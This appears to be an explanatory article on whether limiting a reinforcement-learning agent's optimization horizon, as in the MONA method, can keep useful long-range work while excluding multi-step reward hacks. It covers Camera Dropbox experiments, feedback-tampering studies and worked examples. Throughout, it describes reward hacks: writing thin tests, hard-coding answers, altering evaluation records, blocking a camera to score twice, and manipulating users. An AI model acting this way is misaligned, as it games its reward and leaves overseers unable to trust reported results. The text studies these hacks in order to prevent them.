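# Whether the training horizons needed for useful work and for reward hacking can be separated

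## What is an optimization horizon, and what is a reward hack?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by letting it act, scoring what it does, and making the actions that led to good scores more likely. In each situation, or state, the program (called the agent) takes an action, may receive a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. One full run is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Training changes the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each state. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, learned partly in this way. Developers now use the same method to train language models for jobs that take many steps, such as writing software or operating a computer.

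The optimization horizon is the number of steps ahead whose rewards count when training strengthens or weakens an action. With a horizon of 1, only the action's immediate reward counts, while a horizon as long as the episode also includes every later reward. A reward hack is behaviour that earns a high reward but that the designers would reject if they understood it. Some hacks take several steps and earn their reward only at the end. If training never credits early steps with later rewards, it cannot use the final reward to reinforce the early steps of these hacks. Useful long-range work also earns its reward late, so the same limit can keep training from reinforcing it.

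### How later rewards reach earlier actions

Suppose an agent has to solve a programming problem described in English. It first writes tests, which are sample inputs paired with the outputs a correct program should give, and then writes the program. A grader scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. It then scores the program by the share of the agent's own tests that the program passes. In the Google DeepMind paper *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a fuller version of this task.

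Suppose thorough tests score 0.9 and the program then passes 60% of them, scoring 0.6, for a return of 1.5. Thin tests that are correct but easy also score 0.9, and the program passes all of them, scoring 1.0, for a return of 1.9. Ordinary RL credits each action with all the later rewards in the episode, so it credits writing thin tests with 1.9 and writing thorough tests with 1.5. Training therefore makes thin tests more likely, even though the grader gave both sets of tests the same score.

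Written out, ordinary RL solves this problem at each step $i$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_i + \gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i}\, r_T \,\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, and $r_i$ is the reward for the action it picks in the state at step $i$. The terms after it are the rewards for each later step up to $T$, the last step of the episode. The discount factor $\gamma$ ranges from 0 to 1, and below 1 it shrinks a reward more the later it arrives. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over possible continuations, because both the policy and the environment may involve chance. The max with $\pi$ under it means that training aims to find the policy that makes this average largest. In the programming example, $\gamma$ is 1 and, at the test-writing step, the bracket contains the score for the tests and the score for the program.

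Most of the method's power comes from passing credit back to earlier actions in this way. A sacrifice in chess earns no reward when a player makes it, so a program can learn to play it only from the win many moves later. Training can find the sacrifice without anyone understanding it, and it can find the thin tests in the same way.

### Hacks in one step and hacks in several

Reward hacking arises when the score designers write down differs from what they want. The two hardly differ in chess, where winning is well defined, but they can differ a great deal in conversation or computer use. Farquhar and colleagues classify hacks by the number of steps they need. In a single-step hack, the agent gets a high reward for one undesired action. In a multi-step hack, it follows an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are jointly necessary for the high return.

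The programming task allows both single-step and multi-step hacks. At the second step, the agent can write a program that recognises each test input and prints the expected answer without solving the problem. This is a single-step hack because one action earns the score. In the multi-step hack, the agent first writes thin tests, which earn nothing when written, and then writes a trivial program that passes them but would fail thorough tests. A chatbot flattering its user for a better rating is also a single-step hack, and a very common one.

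In the paper, a step ends when the agent gets a reward or a response from its environment that it could react to. If the agent wrote the tests and the program in one go and got one score for both, the same cheat would count as a single-step hack, even though the behaviour and the harm would be the same.

Farquhar and colleagues expect single-step hacks to be easier to catch than multi-step ones. Over several steps, an agent has far more possible courses of action, its early steps can spoil the measurements an overseer uses to judge later ones, and it can reach situations no human has met. They call this a pragmatic argument, and it requires designers to shrink the step to the largest unit they can evaluate accurately.

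### Shortening the horizon, and putting foresight back

The bluntest remedy drops every term after the first:

$$\max_{\pi}\; r_i$$

This is the same as setting $\gamma$ to 0, and researchers call such training myopic. In the example, thin and thorough tests now both count for 0.9, so training no longer favours the thin ones. It doesn't favour the thorough ones either, and a chess program trained this way would never learn to sacrifice pieces.

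Farquhar and colleagues put foresight back through a second kind of reward. An overseer (a person, a group or a trusted model) looks at the action and estimates how much it improves the prospects for the rest of the task. That estimate is the approval. The overseer gives it on the strength of a forecast, without basing it on what later happened. The objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \left( r^{I}_i + r^{A}_i \right)$$

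where $r^I_i$ is the instantaneous reward, the 0.9 of the example, and $r^A_i$ is the approval. If the overseer adds 0.3 for tests that cover the problem well and nothing for thin ones, thorough tests win by 1.2 to 0.9, and the later score of the program plays no part. The name of the method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval or MONA, describes the division of labour: the optimization looks one step ahead and the overseer looks further. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in *MONA*, a blog post that shares the paper's short title, call the two sources "foresight-via-optimization" and "foresight-via-reward". They regard the second as easier to control, because people decide what to reward and so know which long-range behaviour they are encouraging.

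Between one step and the whole episode lies a range of intermediate horizons, which the paper covers with a version it calls $M$-step myopia:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \left( \mathbb{E}\left[\, r^{I}_i + \gamma\, r^{I}_{i+1} + \dots + \gamma^{M}\, r^{I}_{i+M} \,\right] + r^{A}_{i+M+1} \right)$$

The new symbol $M$ sets the length of a window. Instantaneous rewards inside the window count as they would in ordinary RL, rewards beyond it don't count, and approval of the first action after the window stands in for them. The formula's exact indices shouldn't be given much weight. The sum as printed includes $M+1$ rewards, whereas the paper's prose describes MONA, which counts only one, as having an optimization horizon of 1. When $M$ is 0, the formula also places the approval one step later than the MONA objective does. The convention in the prose is clearer, with a horizon of 1 covering only the action's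 own reward, a horizon of 2 adding the next one, and so on.

A discount factor shrinks distant rewards but doesn't exclude them. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value and one fifty steps away about 0.5%, so a large enough distant reward can still influence the agent. A window excludes rewards beyond its cut-off from direct counting, but if it is longer than one step, those rewards can still influence the agent indirectly. In a three-step task with a horizon of 2, for example, the first action is trained partly on how the second turns out, and the agent has learned how to act at the second step from rewards at the third. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the effect of this coupling is hard to predict, and guess that it is more benign than optimizing for the distant reward directly.

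### Why step-by-step rewards are not enough

Developers often score each step of a long task separately, a practice known as process supervision, but this does not by itself shorten the optimization horizon. Even when the programming agent gets a separate score for its tests, ordinary RL strengthens or weakens the test-writing action based on the sum of that score and the program's score. The agent therefore learns to produce steps that look good individually and also lead to a high total. In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary RL and MONA identical step-level scores and changed only whether later rewards counted toward earlier steps, and the multi-step hacks appeared under ordinary RL.

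Step scores can also depend on future results. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained language models on grade-school mathematics and built two models to score each line of a solution. One learned from human labels of whether the steps so far were correct. The other learned only from whether the finished solution reached the right answer, so a policy that maximizes its score at every step maximizes the estimated chance of a right final answer. In mathematics the difference between the scorers mattered little, and the outcome-trained scorer agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with its own training labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues warn against generalizing this to other fields, where bad conduct can improve the outcome, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting more satisfaction.

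So a short horizon requires that training not pass later rewards back to earlier steps, and that a step's own reward not be based on later results. The human-labelled version in the mathematics study came close to meeting both conditions. It treated each step as a separate episode, generated 96 candidates for the next line, kept the highest-scoring one and continued from there. Its final-answer error was 12.9%, compared with 12.7% for the outcome-trained version, though the problems had a cap of 15 steps.

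### Horizon, task length and the ability to plan

Task length is how long the whole job takes, and it can far exceed the optimization horizon. An agent can take ten thousand steps in an episode while training credits each step with only its own reward and approval.

An agent's ability to plan is also distinct from its optimization horizon. A language model first learns by predicting the next word of existing text, which is about as short a horizon as training can have, yet it learns to write whole coherent paragraphs because it imitates text written by people who plan. If a developer then trains it on ratings of single replies, it can still write a sensible twelve-month plan for opening a bakery, even though it was never rewarded for anything that happened in month six. Shortening the horizon prevents training from teaching the agent through distant consequences, but the agent keeps what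 it can already work out within a single step.

A horizon is also a number of steps, and steps vary in size. A step may be a mouse click or a week of research that ends in a report. If it is a week of research, training with a horizon of 1 still optimizes a whole week of conduct against a single score. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat choosing the step size and choosing the horizon as nearly the same decision. They want each step to be safely smaller than what an agent would need to do something unacceptably dangerous in a single step.

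### Where the idea comes from

In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which take whichever action their overseer would rate highest instead of pursuing a goal in the world. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned a version of this into an algorithm. Its agent optimizes approval with a discount factor of 0 and asks for approval of a second action, sampled separately from the one it takes, so that corrupting the feedback does not favor the action that corrupted it. The term "process supervision" came into use through blog posts by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun in 2022, and that year's mathematics study was the first comparative test of the idea on a natural-language task. The study also argued that feedback on single actions removes the motive to tamper, because later changes in a user's preferences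 no longer affect the reward for the action that caused them. MONA followed in January 2025, and Farquhar and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. In the discussion under the MONA blog post, one co-author traced his version of the idea to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, and described the paper's contribution as writing the idea up rigorously, separating it from other things called process supervision, and testing it.

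### What the incentive theorem covers

Theorem 3.1, the paper's central formal claim, is about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if it could score higher by setting that quantity directly. In a causal diagram, this means that a chain of arrows runs from the agent's action through the quantity to something that training maximizes. Under ordinary RL, training maximizes every later reward, so the agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward in the episode. Under MONA, training maximizes only the immediate reward and the approval, so the agent has a control incentive only on those two and the immediate state. It therefore gains nothing by preparing a hack for later, but it can still gain by making its present action look better to the overseer than it is.

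An older experiment by Uesato and colleagues (2020) fits the theorem. Their agents collected apples in a simulated 3D world where the distance between two movable blocks stored the agents' feedback, so pushing a block changed the score. The ordinary RL agent tampered in 78% of episodes. Two agents that optimized approval myopically, without the separately sampled action, tampered in 26% and 18%. These two tampered when the blocks lay on their way to the apples, but did not set up chances to tamper. Sampling a separate action lowered their rates to 12% and 6%. An agent whose feedback could not be changed by tampering also had a rate of 6%. The approval came from a network already trained on the true rewards, which is a better overseer than anyone is likely to have in practice.

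The theorem covers only a horizon of 1. With a longer horizon, the same reasoning gives the agent a control incentive on everything within it. Even without an incentive, an agent can stumble into the first half of a hack because that half happens to score well in the short run. Lengthening the horizon also doesn't always improve results. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which a one-step agent earns the best possible return, 91, and a two-step agent earns −91. They also take seriously Richard Ngo's worry that an agent may acquire its own goals and reason its way to a long-term scheme that no reward ever encouraged.

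They advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA because the harm those systems could do was limited, developers could probably still detect and patch their hacks, and better monitoring was an easier first step. They made an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare disguised failures and do not trust the monitor to catch them all. Their concern was that MONA could miss good strategies that no overseer would have foreseen. Their example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would have had great difficulty finding it.

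That drawback is greatest at a horizon of 1, but the horizon can be longer. As a rule of thumb, Farquhar and colleagues say, a longer horizon gives a more powerful system with more potential for multi-step hacks. The rule does not settle whether power and hacking grow at the same pace, or whether some horizon is long enough to train most valuable long-range work but too short to train most multi-step reward hacks. Most useful work may break into short pieces that an overseer can judge, in which case a short horizon would lose little. Or good plans and exploits may both depend on early steps that are rewarded only later, in which case any limit on the horizon would remove both or neither.

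## What would it mean for the two horizons to be separable?

Whether limiting the optimization horizon can preserve useful work while preventing reward hacks depends on two numbers. The work horizon is the shortest optimization horizon at which training produces acceptable work on a given task. The hack horizon is the shortest optimization horizon at which training favours a given hack over the intended behaviour. A developer can get the work without the hack only if the work horizon is shorter than the hack horizon, by training at a horizon at least as long as the first and shorter than the second. This range is the workable window. All three terms are defined for this reference and are not standard in the field.

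The closest formal concept to the work horizon is the effective planning window. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines it, roughly, as the smallest number of steps an agent must look ahead so that every policy that looks best over those steps is also optimal for the whole task. The work horizon is a weaker requirement, because acceptable work can fall well short of optimal. Optimal here also means optimal for the reward as written. If that reward is wrong, the optimal policy may be a hack, and an agent that looks far enough ahead will find it.

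### A worked example

Suppose an agent starting a long job can choose among three plans. The useful plan gives a reward of −1 at step 1, perhaps because the agent reads the documentation instead of producing anything, and 10 at step 12. The shortcut hack gives 6 at step 2, when the agent submits a program that does nothing except satisfy a weak check. The setup hack gives −1 at step 1, when the agent alters the records that a later evaluation relies on, and 20 at step 30, when it receives an excellent evaluation. These numbers are made up, rewards are not discounted, and we consider only the choice at step 1.

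| Horizon | Useful plan | Shortcut hack | Setup hack | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | the shortcut, tied with doing nothing |
| 2 to 11 | −1 | 6 | −1 | the shortcut hack |
| 12 to 29 | 9 | 6 | −1 | the useful plan |
| 30 or more | 9 | 6 | 19 | the setup hack |

The work horizon is 12, the hack horizon of the setup hack is 30, and the workable window runs from 12 to 29.

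A shortcut hack earns the reward without doing the work, so it takes less time. A setup hack first changes the situation, at a short-term loss, so that the agent can collect a high reward later. Training favors shortcuts when the horizon is too short and setups when it is too long.

Only the hack horizons of setup hacks cap the window. A shortcut limits the training horizon from below instead. Taken literally, the definition gives the shortcut a hack horizon of 1, because it earns 0 there and the useful plan earns −1, and counting that would close the window. But the shortcut stops beating the useful plan at horizon 12. The work horizon already accounts for this, because training doesn't produce acceptable work while a shortcut earns more reward.

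In the table, the useful plan needs a horizon of 12 steps with or without the shortcut. A shortcut can raise this lower limit if the plan's reward arrives in parts, say 5 at step 12 and 5 at step 20. Without the shortcut, the plan becomes the best choice at a horizon of 12, where it scores 4 against 0 for doing nothing. With the shortcut, it becomes the best choice only at 20, where it scores 9 against the shortcut's 6. A shortcut worth 10 would beat the useful plan at every horizon from 2 upward, so no choice of horizon would help and someone would have to fix the check.

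The upper limit is just as fragile. If the setup hack's reward moves from step 30 to step 8, training favours the shortcut at horizons 2 to 7 and the setup hack from 8 on. Training never favours the useful plan, because the setup hack is now rewarded sooner than the work.

It also matters whether a developer shortens the horizon with a cut-off or a discount factor. Suppose the setup hack's reward is back at step 30 and the developer uses a discount factor γ. The useful plan beats the setup hack only while $10\gamma^{11} > 20\gamma^{29}$, which holds for γ below about 0.962. At that value the useful plan is worth 5.55 and the shortcut 5.77, and at lower values the useful plan trails by more. So no discount factor selects the useful plan. Training favours the shortcut when γ is below about 0.963 and the setup hack when it is above. With the same rewards, any cut-off from 12 to 29 selects the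 useful plan.

Both patterns have a counterpart in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), which studies systems that can change what their users want and so change the reward they receive. In one example, a recommender can serve news or clickbait. At a horizon of 1, it always does best with clickbait, which raises immediate reward. At a longer horizon, the user's later loss of trust also counts, and the system does better with news. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. In another example, a longer horizon favors manipulation. A system can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist with a single action, but this increases total reward only from the third step of influence, once his new enthusiasm has made up for his initial dislike. The hack horizon therefore depends on when the gain exceeds the initial loss,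 and a hack that takes one action can still have a hack horizon of several steps.

The same work includes a theorem about influence like Bob's in settings where the user has two possible reward functions and the change between them is irreversible. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best the system could get without it, then the change is optimal at some sufficiently long horizon. Applied to setup hacks, this suggests that any setup that produces a lasting gain in reward has a finite hack horizon. The length of that horizon depends on the task.

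### What approval changes

Approval reduces the lower limit. Suppose the overseer gives the useful plan's first step an approval of 8 and gives the two hacks none. (For simplicity, the example adds approval at step 1, whereas the $M$-step objective places it after the window.) The useful plan now scores 7 at horizons too short to include its own reward and 17 at longer ones. With the setup hack's reward at step 8, the useful plan wins at horizons 1 to 7, whereas without approval it won at none. With that reward back at step 30, the useful plan wins at horizons 1 to 29. The lower limit has fallen from 12 to 1, and the upper limit is still one step before the setup hack's reward.

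Slightly surprisingly, lengthening the horizon from 1 step to 2 makes the overseer's job harder here. At a horizon of 1, any approval above 1 is enough, because it only has to offset the useful plan's own penalty. At a horizon of 2, the approval must exceed 7, because the shortcut's reward of 6 now counts too. The job stays harder until the horizon reaches 12. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) makes the related point that an agent with a short horizon can still stumble into a hack that is rewarded immediately.

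An approval above 10 would also make the useful plan beat the setup hack at every horizon, so the overseer could in principle remove the upper limit. But it would have to offset a reward it may not know exists. If the hack's reward were 200 instead of 20, the approval would have to be above 190. The overseer could also mistake altering the records for sensible preparation and give it the same approval of 8. The useful plan and the setup hack would then tie at horizons 1 to 11, and the lower limit would go back up to 12.

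### One horizon for many tasks

A developer training a general-purpose agent on thousands of tasks would like one horizon for all of them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes short-sighted training as a way to avoid optimizing over long horizons without hurting performance over shorter ones, but also says that it reduces performance. Both statements can be true if some tasks have work horizons under the limit and some don't. There is reason to expect such variety, since Jiang, Singh and Tewari found in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* that features of a task's rewards and dynamics bound how much a planner loses by looking less far ahead than the task specifies.

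For one horizon to serve everything, most work horizons have to lie below most hack horizons. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the median work horizon is 10 steps and the median hack horizon is 40. Suppose also that both vary widely, so that about two thirds of each lie within a factor of 4 of the median (a log-normal distribution). The typical hack then takes four times as long to pay as the typical task, which sounds like a comfortable gap. The choice of horizon comes out like this:

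| Horizon | Tasks with acceptable work | Hacks still excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 93% |
| 10 | 50% | 84% |
| 20 | 69% | 69% |
| 40 | 84% | 50% |
| 80 | 93% | 31% |

Improving the figure in one column worsens the figure in the other. To train 95% of tasks and exclude 95% of hacks with this much spread, the median hack horizon would have to be nearly a hundred times the median work horizon. If two thirds of each lay within a factor of 2 of its median, about ten times would be enough. So even if hacks are longer than useful work on average, we can conclude very little from that alone about whether the two horizons are separable. How widely each varies matters at least as much.

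The table also overstates how separable the horizons are, because it counts hacks one at a time. A task may offer many hacks, and one with a hack horizon inside the limit is enough to spoil training. If a task offers 20 hacks and the chosen horizon independently excludes each with a probability of 90%, it excludes all 20 only about 12% of the time. Real hacks are not independent, and training can reinforce a hack only if the agent tries it, so the true chance of avoiding spoiled training could be much higher. Even so, the hack with the shortest horizon on a task matters more than the average one.

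Separability may not require a single horizon that suits every task. Suppose one task has a work horizon of 5 and a hack horizon of 15, and another has 50 and 150. Each task has a range of horizons long enough for the work but too short for the hack, though the two ranges don't overlap. A developer who could set the horizon for each task could still get the work without the hack in both. Work and hack horizons might well increase together in this way. In a simulated grid world, Farquhar and colleagues found that a larger grid raised both the horizon needed for the intended behaviour and the one needed for the hack. They could observe the hack because they had designed the environment around it. In practice, they note, developers won't know how complex the hack is and will have to estimate conservatively. Developers can find the work horizon by trying longer horizons until the work is good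 enough, but they have no comparable way to find the horizon of a hack nobody has thought of.

### Where one number per task is not enough

The definitions rely on each behaviour switching on once as the horizon grows and then staying on. Farquhar and colleagues show in an appendix that this can fail for useful work. In their three-step problem, the agent's only decision is between an upper and a lower path. A one-step agent earns 91 and a two-step agent earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower one would produce those totals. An agent with a horizon of 1 compares 1 with −1 and goes up. With a horizon of 2 it compares −9 with 9 and goes down. With a horizon of 3 it compares 91 with −91 and goes up again.

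By the definition above, the work horizon of this problem is 1, but a horizon of 2 fails. Only a horizon as long as the episode is guaranteed to earn the most reward. Hacks can behave in the same way. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* includes contrived cases in which a form of influence switches between optimal and not optimal any number of times as the horizon grows, though it says most forms probably stop switching eventually. A workable window may therefore contain horizons that don't work, so testing horizons of 10 and 20 does not guarantee that 15 will work.

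Training can also teach a hack that is longer than the horizon, if the hack's setup happens to score well early and what remains is short enough to optimize. In the worked example, suppose the setup hack also gives a reward of 12 at step 5. At a horizon of 12, it then scores 11 against the useful plan's 9, so training favours it even though the reward of 20 at step 30 is still beyond the horizon. From step 19 onward, that reward falls within the horizon, so training also reinforces whatever the agent does to collect it.

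For this reason Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that myopic training rules out any particular class of hacks. They consider hacks found by accident much less dangerous than hacks found by deliberate optimization, and they think a myopic agent is very unlikely to stumble on a long hack that looks good but is harmful. This is an empirical judgement, and it seems more secure for elaborate hacks than for simple ones, but simple tampering did happen in the apple-collecting experiment.

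### A formal precedent, with a different cause

In an older result unrelated to reward hacking, a middle horizon does best. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied agents that plan with a model of their environment, meaning an estimate of where each action is likely to lead. The agent builds the model from limited data, so it contains errors. The paper separates two horizons that are usually the same. The evaluation horizon is part of the problem and is used to judge how well the agent has done, while the planning horizon can be chosen by the developer. Discount factors control both. A discount factor $\gamma$ is commonly converted to $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so 0.99 corresponds to 100 steps and 0.9 to 10.

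The explanation is that, for fixed states, actions and rewards, the planning horizon controls the size of the set of policies that would be optimal under some possible dynamics. If γ is 0 and there are no ties, the set contains only the policy that always takes the highest immediate reward. As γ rises, the set never loses a member, and for γ close enough to 1 it contains at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ policies, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states. With 2 actions and 10 states, it grows from 1 policy to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible. A larger set gives the planner more ways to fit noise in its data, as a very flexible curve does with a small sample.

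Jiang and colleagues turn this into a bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss from planning with γ in the estimated model is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_{R,\gamma}|}{\delta}}$$

Here $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ is the discount factor of the evaluation, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $n$ is the number of samples for each state and action, and $|\Pi_{R,\gamma}|$ is the number of policies in the collection. The left-hand term bounds the loss from short-sightedness, and it falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The right-hand term bounds the loss from trusting a faulty model, and it grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks with more data. The sum tends to be smallest at an intermediate $\gamma$. For the small amounts of data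 in the paper's experiments, the bound is close to the largest possible loss, so it is more useful for showing the shape of the trade-off than for estimating its size.

The first experiment used 1,000 randomly generated problems with 10 states, 2 actions and an evaluation discount factor of 0.99. The best planning discount factor was on average well below 0.99, and it rose as the agent got more data. The second experiment used an accurate model of a game too large to search completely, in which a robot explores a map and collects rocks. The planner sampled 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures before each move. In all three cases an intermediate planning depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. A follow-up, *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), estimated that the collection of policies grows gradually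 with the discount factor on random problems. If it grew abruptly, the horizon would be a poor way to control its size. The effect also appears in current systems such as *HaM-World* (2026), which plans with a learned neural model and did best with planning horizons of 6 to 14 steps on four control tasks. At 20 steps, scores on three of the four tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the default horizon.

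So a best middle horizon can exist, for well-understood reasons. The counting result applies directly to reward hacking because it holds for any fixed reward, including a wrong one. A shorter horizon leaves fewer policies for training to choose among, but the count doesn't depend on which policies are removed, so shortening the horizon can remove an excellent long plan as easily as a hack.

The rest of the argument doesn't carry over, because more data reduces model error but doesn't correct a wrong reward. In the formal results, the reward is either known exactly or estimated from samples that are right on average, and more samples bring the model closer to the truth. The case for a short horizon then weakens, and with unlimited data the best planning horizon is the evaluation horizon. When the reward is wrong, more data makes the agent better at earning that reward, so the case for a limit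 gets stronger as the agent improves. Farquhar and colleagues similarly distinguish overfitting, a failure to generalize, from reward hacking, which can happen even when generalization is perfect.

The difference also affects how a developer would find the best horizon. For model error, Jiang and colleagues show that a developer can use the standard procedure of holding back some of the data, planning on the rest with several discount factors, and keeping the one that scores best on the held-back data. This came close to the best fixed discount factor at every sample size they tried. But in a hackable environment, the held-back data contains the same wrong reward as the training data. In the worked example, a developer who chose the horizon with the highest measured return would pick 30 or more, because the setup hack returns 19 and the useful plan returns 9. To find the window, the developer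 needs a second score that the hack cannot raise, and anyone who could easily get such a score would train on it directly.

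## Has any experiment found a horizon that keeps the task and excludes the hack?

Yes, but researchers appear to have tried middle horizons in only one environment, Camera Dropbox, a puzzle on a 16-square grid. For a range of horizons, the agent learns to do the job without the hack. All but one of the published experiments with language models used two-step episodes, which leave no middle horizon to test. The exception used longer episodes, but the model did not learn a hack.

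### The puzzle and its hack

Farquhar and colleagues based Camera Dropbox on a toy problem that Stuart Armstrong posted in 2015. An agent moves around a 4 by 4 grid with a hole in the bottom left corner and two boxes. The designers want it to push one box into the hole. A camera at the right-hand end of the bottom row faces the hole, and the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. If the agent first leaves a box on the bottom row, that box blocks the camera's view, and the agent can push both boxes into the hole.

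The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. It earns at most 0.99 with one box and at least 1.50 with two, so over the full episode the hack always earns more than the job. The researchers also kept a second score, which the agent never received, to tell the job from the hack at every horizon. This score gives 1 for the first box and takes away 1 for every further box.

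They trained the agent with value iteration, a method that works out how much reward the agent can still collect from each possible position. It starts by assuming that no position is worth anything and then repeats one update:

$$V_k(s) = \max_a\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,a) + V_{k-1}(s') \,\right], \qquad V_0(s) = 0$$

Here $s$ is a position, $a$ is a move, $s'$ is the position the move leads to, and $k$ counts the updates. After $k$ updates, the value of a position reflects only the rewards for the next $k$ moves. The agent acts on the values it has after $M$ updates, so the optimization horizon is exactly $M$. The researchers varied $M$ from 1, which is MONA, to 50, which is ordinary RL.

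One case can be worked through by hand, leaving approval out. With columns numbered from the left and rows from the bottom, the hole is at column 1, row 1. One box starts at column 2, row 2, the other at column 3, row 3, and the agent starts directly above the first box. To do the task as intended, the agent pushes the first box down, walks right and then down to get behind it, and pushes it left into the hole. That takes 4 moves and earns 0.96. The quickest hack takes 14 moves and earns 1.86. In one version, the agent pushes the first box down and leaves it there to block the camera, pushes the second box to the left-hand column and down into the hole, and then goes back to push the first box in.

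With a horizon below 4, the agent can't reach any reward from the starting position. With a horizon of 4 to 11, it does the job. The hack takes 14 moves, but it appears at a horizon of 12 because its first two moves (pushing the box down and stepping right) are also the first two moves of the job. Once the agent has made them, 12 moves of the hack remain, so an agent with a horizon of 12 changes course. The safe range from this position is therefore 4 to 11, rather than the 4 to 13 that the hack's length suggests.

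### What happened as the horizon grew

Farquhar and colleagues ran the agent from many starting positions and recorded how often it failed, did the job or hacked at each horizon. As the horizon grew, the most common outcome changed from failing to doing the job, and then to hacking. The change is gradual because the hack is easier to reach from some starting positions than from others.

To get an approval signal, the researchers solved the puzzle for the hidden score and used the resulting policy as a stand-in for a good overseer. The approval for a move was the reward this policy could expect to earn afterwards. Since the policy never pushes in a second box, blocking the camera doesn't raise its expected reward, and the approval gives the agent no reason to block it. The researchers added this approval to the reward at every step, whereas their formula for $M$-step myopia adds it once, after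 the window. With exact approval, a horizon of 1 was enough for the task, and the hack appeared only at longer horizons.

A real overseer makes mistakes, so they then added random noise to the approval. With more noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without hacking. The paper shows these results in charts and doesn't state the limits of the safe range in its text. In a 2025 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, put the range at "something like five to 15". That's an estimate from conversation, but it seems to be the closest anyone has come to giving a measured range.

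Lindner explained that noise mostly raises the lower end of the range. The number of steps needed to reach the hack's reward stays about the same, but an agent with a poor overseer has to look further ahead to make up for the overseer's mistakes. This explanation is incomplete, because an agent with no approval at all needed a longer horizon to do the job but hacked less than an agent whose approval had noise with a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as large as the reward for a box. Very bad approval can therefore encourage the hack, perhaps because random errors sometimes favour positions that lead towards it.

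Two other variations changed the puzzle. The larger grid already mentioned raised both the work horizon and the hack horizon. In the other variation, the researchers replaced the two solid boxes with four partly transparent ones and varied how many were needed to block the camera, from one to three. The more boxes the hack needed, the longer the horizon could be without causing it. The intended task was still to push in one box, so this is probably the paper's clearest evidence that the hack horizon depends on the length of the hack. The researchers also tracked a worse hack that the extra boxes made possible, in which the agent pushes more than two boxes into the hole.

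### The same puzzle with a neural network

Value iteration has to consider every position, which is impossible for a system as complicated as a language model. Farquhar and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison between MONA and ordinary RL with a neural network trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO). To apply MONA, they cut each run into one-step episodes and added the exact approval to the reward for each step. On average over ten trials, the network learned to push in one box with MONA and learned the hack with ordinary PPO.

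MONA could have achieved this by making the hack unprofitable or just by steering the agent away from ever trying it. To tell these apart, the researchers started training from a network that already hacked every time. MONA trained the hack away in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. In this puzzle at least, the short horizon removes the incentive to hack, so it works even when the agent has already found the hack.

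Heath's March 2026 reproduction gives figures for the PPO comparison. Ordinary RL ended up hacking 91.5% of the time and doing the intended job 7.7% of the time, while MONA with exact approval hacked 0.0% of the time and did the intended job 99.9%. These figures confirm what the original team recorded, but they come from the team's released data, not an independent rerun. Heath did rerun the value-iteration version.

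Heath's new contribution is to replace exact approval with approval learned from data. One classifier predicts how likely a move is to end in the intended behaviour, another predicts how likely it is to end in the hack, and the approval is the difference between the two. The best run had a horizon of 1. It never hacked, but it completed the task only 11.9% of the time. Its average true score was −0.363, compared with −0.50 for an agent that never gets a box into the hole over a full episode.

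Heath attributes this to too little training. The runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations ran only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to hack, as Heath points out, so the zero hacking rate is weak evidence of safety. The method also needs examples of the hack to train the second classifier, whereas MONA is meant to work when nobody can recognise the hack.

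The reproduction adds little evidence about which horizons keep the task and exclude the hack. It tested only two limited horizons, 1 and 4, both below the range Lindner gave for noisy approval. Heath lists wider sweeps over the horizon as future work.

### The hack is longer by construction

In Camera Dropbox, to collect the second reward, the agent has to do the job, which is putting a box in the hole, and also block the camera and deliver another box. The hack's extra reward therefore can't arrive before the job's reward could have, so the rules nearly guaranteed a gap between the two horizons. The results still show how the gap changes when the overseer is poor or the hack gets harder, but they don't show how often real hacks take longer than real work.

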